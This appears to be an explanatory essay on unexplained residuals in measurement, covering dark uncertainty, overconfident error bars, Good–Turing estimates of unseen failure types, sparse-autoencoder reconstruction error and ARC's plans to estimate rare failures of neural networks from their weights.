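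An engineer can use the same method when several teams test one machine learning system. Suppose five teams each test the question-answering system on their own set of 1,000 questions and measure failure rates of 24%, 27%, 30%, 33% and 36%. Each rate has a sampling uncertainty of about 1.4 points, but the standard deviation of the five rates is 4.7 points, which leaves about 4.5 points of dark uncertainty. A result of 35% from a sixth team would therefore not be surprising. The extra scatter could come from the choice of questions, the strictness of the answer keys or small differences in how the teams ran the system, but the engineer cannot tell which from the five rates alone.

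### Errors that every measurement shares

Dark uncertainty is visible only where measurements differ. *Titanic overconfidence* (Dixson, Pintar and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed three measurements of the width of tiny lines like those on computer chips. Two kinds of electron microscope gave 12.9 ± 0.3 nm and 13.4 ± 0.2 nm, and X-ray scattering gave 12.6 ± 0.3 nm. Each range was meant to cover the true value 95% of the time.

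If all three methods are assumed to measure the same width without bias, combining them gives a smaller uncertainty than any of them has alone. Allowing for dark uncertainty gives 13.0 ± 0.8 nm, a range up to five times as wide. The dark uncertainty is estimated at 0.5 nm, but with only three measurements it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.3 nm.

Dixson and colleagues point out that an error common to all the methods would be unobservable. If every method made the lines look 1 nm too wide, the three results would agree or disagree exactly as they do now. Similarly, five teams that test a question-answering system with the same faulty answer key will not discover the fault by comparing their totals.

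One suggested test is to deliberately change a suspected influence, such as the tilt of a microscope's electron beam, while measuring the width of a line. The corrected width should stay the same, because the line has not changed. If the corrected width changes, the correction is wrong. This test can add a source of error to the budget, with a measured size, but only if somebody already suspects that source.

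### Overconfident error bars

The scatter in measurements of G is an unusually well-known case of a common problem. In *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) compared historical measurements and recommended values of physical constants with what was later known. They found that physicists had consistently underestimated their errors, much as people do in psychological tests of overconfidence.

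According to figures quoted on the blog Overcoming Bias, 7% of 306 estimates of particle properties fell outside ranges that should have excluded only 2%. In seven other sets of estimates, the share outside the range was between 7% and 57%, with a median of 14%.

Better instruments do not necessarily solve this problem. In *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, Shlyakhter (1994) followed successive measurements of how long a neutron lives outside an atomic nucleus. The errors became smaller over time, but so did the stated uncertainties, and many results remained more than two stated uncertainties from the later value. Shlyakhter recommends widening new uncertainties by a safety factor based on past errors in the same field. This is sensible where there is a long record, but it assumes that people will remain as overconfident as they were.

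Overconfidence makes large residuals more common than rules based on a normal distribution assume. In a much larger survey, *Not Normal*, Bailey (2016) analysed 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in medicine, physics and other fields. Disagreements of more than five standard uncertainties were up to 100,000 times as common as a normal distribution predicts. The differences often roughly followed a *Cauchy distribution*, which has a single peak like a normal distribution but far more extreme values.

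If residuals follow a Cauchy distribution with the stated uncertainty as its scale, about 30% of them will exceed twice their uncertainty by chance, instead of the usual 5%. Builders who rely on uncertainties that are too small will therefore often search for a missing source of error when the fault is in the uncertainties. They can check for this by repeating the comparison on several sets of questions and counting how often the residual exceeds twice its uncertainty.

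### What a residual can reveal

A residual is a net amount, so it can hide large omissions that cancel. Suppose the question-answering system's budget leaves out 50 failures caused by outdated documents, while a lenient answer key passes 50 wrong answers. The budget will still add up to the observed number of failures. If somebody then corrects the key, 50 unexplained failures will appear even though the system has not changed.

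The builders can bound the number of failures from a missing source only by assuming that the omissions do not offset each other. If every omission adds failures, and the residual is 20 with a standard uncertainty of 15, a single unlisted source probably causes at most about 50 failures (20 + 2 × 15). If omissions can offset each other, the source could cause many more. There may also be no missing source, since most of the builders' earlier residual of 120 came from an interaction between the retriever and the writer.

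Measuring how a residual changes with conditions can narrow down its cause, but describing the pattern well does not explain it. Virgo's engineers found this when they fitted a curve to their excess noise.

A residual also reflects only errors that occur under the test conditions. If all 1,000 questions are in English, the listed contributions may add up exactly to the measured total even though the system has a fault that affects every question in Spanish. Measuring the total or the contributions more accurately can't reveal that fault, because it adds nothing to the total. The builders have to test some questions in Spanish to find it.

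### Failure types nobody has seen

Reading failures one by one gives the builders another way to judge whether their list is complete. Suppose they review 200 failures, sort them by type, and find that 12 types appear exactly once. The *Good–Turing estimate*, which grew out of Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking and which his colleague I. J. Good published in 1953, puts the chance that the next failure belongs to an unseen type at

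12/200 = 6%

To see why this works, suppose the builders set aside one of the 200 failures at random and treat it as the next one. Its type is missing from the other 199 only if that type appears only once in the whole set, which is true of 12 of the 200 failures.

The estimate's standard uncertainty from sampling is roughly √(n₁ + 2n₂)/N, where n₁ is the number of types that appear once among the N failures and n₂ is the number that appear twice. With n₁ = 12 and n₂ = 5, this is about 2.3 percentage points. If the system fails on 30% of questions, failures of unseen types should affect about 1.8% of all questions, give or take 0.7 points.

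The calculation needs the 200 failures and the next one to be independent random draws from the same population. Duplicates can make the list look far too complete. If faulty logging software records every failure twice, no type will appear exactly once, and the estimate will be zero.

The builders also have to decide what counts as one type of failure before they start counting. "The writer misread a date" and "the writer misread a price" might be two types or one. If the builders merge all the failures into five broad types, probably none will appear only once, and the estimate will again fall to zero even though the system hasn't changed. Even with sensible definitions, the 6% could belong to one moderately common type or to dozens of very rare ones, and it doesn't measure how harmful they are.

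Changed inputs are a more serious problem for the estimate. Suppose the company adds scanned contracts to the collection, and the system starts to misread tables that run across two pages. This failure was impossible before the change, so the 6% did not include it, and a larger sample of the old failures would not have revealed it. Replacing a component causes the same problem, because the new component can fail in new ways. After either change, the builders should review a fresh sample and make a new estimate from it.

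### The unexplained part of a network

Researchers who study the inside of language models face a related problem, because they can list only some of what a network computes. At each layer, the network represents a token as a long list of numbers, called its *activation*. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller program trained to rebuild each activation by adding a few patterns from a large dictionary. Many of these patterns, called *features*, respond to something a person can recognise, such as a particular city or a mistake in code.

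The rebuilt activation is not exact. The difference is the *reconstruction error*:

activation = sum of the active features + reconstruction error

This is closure by construction, because the error term is whatever the dictionary fails to capture.

*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Riggs and Tegmark, 2024) examined whether this remainder has any structure. A linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error and more than 90% of the variation in its size. Larger autoencoders also tended to have high error on the same passages of text as smaller ones. The error is therefore far from random. The part that the linear function could not predict seemed to contain fewer undiscovered features than the part it could, so enlarging the autoencoder may not remove it.

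The formula can predict that an autoencoder will do badly on a passage without explaining what the network is computing there. The features an autoencoder finds can also vary between training runs. In 2025, Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same data from different random starting points and found that, in one large example, they shared only about 30% of their features. Part of what one autoencoder explains may therefore depend on its starting point.

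Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) shows the unexplained remainder explicitly. The researchers trained a related kind of dictionary to imitate some of a language model's layers, then graphed how the features influence each other and the model's next word for a given prompt. They added *error nodes* for the parts of the layers' output that the features failed to reproduce. These nodes have only outgoing arrows, because the researchers could measure the missing part's effects but not its causes.

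The graph reproduces the model's output on that prompt when it includes the error nodes. Without them, the researchers' largest replacement for the layers chose the same next token as the original model only about half the time. This rate of agreement is a better guide to the importance of the unexplained part than the size of that part, because small errors can accumulate from layer to layer until they change the answer. The rate is not a percentage of the computation, however. In a companion study, Anthropic's researchers reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

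### Small shares of activity

A small unexplained share of a network's activity could cause a large share of its failures, because a model's answer depends on differences between scores. Suppose the known features give the right answer a score of 10.2 and a wrong answer 10.0, and the unexplained part adds 0.3 to the wrong one. The model then picks the wrong answer, which scores 10.3 to the right answer's 10.2, although the unexplained part supplied about 3% of the wrong answer's score.

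Averages can also hide activity that is rare but strong. Suppose an unexplained pattern appears on 1% of questions, and on those questions it is as large as all the other activity, measured by squared size. Averaged over all questions, it makes up only about 1% of the activity. If it makes the model fail whenever it appears, and the model fails on 2% of all questions, it causes half the failures.

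An error's effect on a model's output depends on its direction as well as its size. In 2024, Gurnee found that replacing an activation with an autoencoder's reconstruction of it changed a model's predictions much more than a random change of the same size did. Lee and Heimersheim later compared these errors with random changes that better resembled real activations, and the errors' effect on the output no longer looked unusually large. The conclusion can therefore depend on which random changes are used for comparison.

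Researchers could estimate the share of failures due to the unexplained part, the reconstruction error, by removing it and rerunning the model on a sample of questions it got wrong and a sample it got right. If this repaired 10 wrong answers and spoiled 60 right ones, the reconstruction error would be helping the model more often than hurting it on those questions. The experiment would still have the usual problems of replacement.

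### Estimating rare failures from the weights

Some failures are so rare that they may not appear until a system is in use. If a failure happens once in a million runs, a test of a million runs has a 37% chance of missing it. Measuring its rate to within about 10% would take 100 million runs. If a test of a million runs finds no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in a million, at 95% confidence.

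The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, hopes to use a network's *weights*, the numbers that determine what it computes, to estimate mathematically how often the network will fail catastrophically. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the plan. Researchers would record the structure the network acquires during training and use that record to improve the estimate. They would then train the network to make the estimate smaller. In principle, this could work even if no test had ever produced a catastrophic failure.

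ARC calls its estimates *mechanistic*, a term it admits it has not defined clearly. The main rule is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. For example, suppose someone wants to know what fraction of the numbers up to about a billion have an even number of prime factors, and she finds that 60 of the 100 she checks do. Ordinary sampling gives an estimate of 60%. A mechanistic estimate starts from a general argument that the fraction should be about half and corrects it only for the 100 numbers she checked, so it stays almost exactly at 50%, which is much closer to the truth.

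The mechanistic estimate is only as good as the argument behind it. If the numbers had some hidden regularity, sampling might detect it while the mechanistic estimate missed it. ARC answers that any such regularity should have an explanation, which researchers could then add to the estimate. Much of the programme depends on the hope that researchers will be able to find these explanations.

The best evidence so far comes from simple networks with random weights. ARC reports a method for estimating such a network's average output when its inputs follow a normal distribution. The method works layer by layer, using the mean, spread and finer statistical details of the numbers in one layer to calculate those of the next. It takes less computation than running the network on random inputs to reach the same accuracy.

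This is an advantage over sampling, but ARC measures accuracy as an average over many random settings of the weights. A trained network is a single, highly unusual setting, and a dangerous behaviour would be part of what makes it unusual. ARC says it does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to find such structure and use it in an estimate, and it considers continued failure to find good examples a serious warning sign.

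An earlier paper from ARC's research, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), compared ways to estimate how often small trained language models would produce a particular unlikely token. Extrapolating from the model's activations worked better than ordinary sampling. *Importance sampling*, which concentrates on inputs likely to trigger the output and then corrects for having favoured them, worked better still. So methods that run the model can also estimate rare events if they choose the inputs well.

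All of these methods need a precise definition of the failure. A successful estimator could therefore add an entry to an error budget for a failure that nobody has observed, but only if somebody has already described that type of failure.

The estimate would also need a description of the inputs. ARC accepts that researchers have to learn from real data how often people ask for homework help or relationship advice, because they can't get this from the model's weights. If users start asking for something else, the estimate will be wrong even if the analysis of the weights is perfect.
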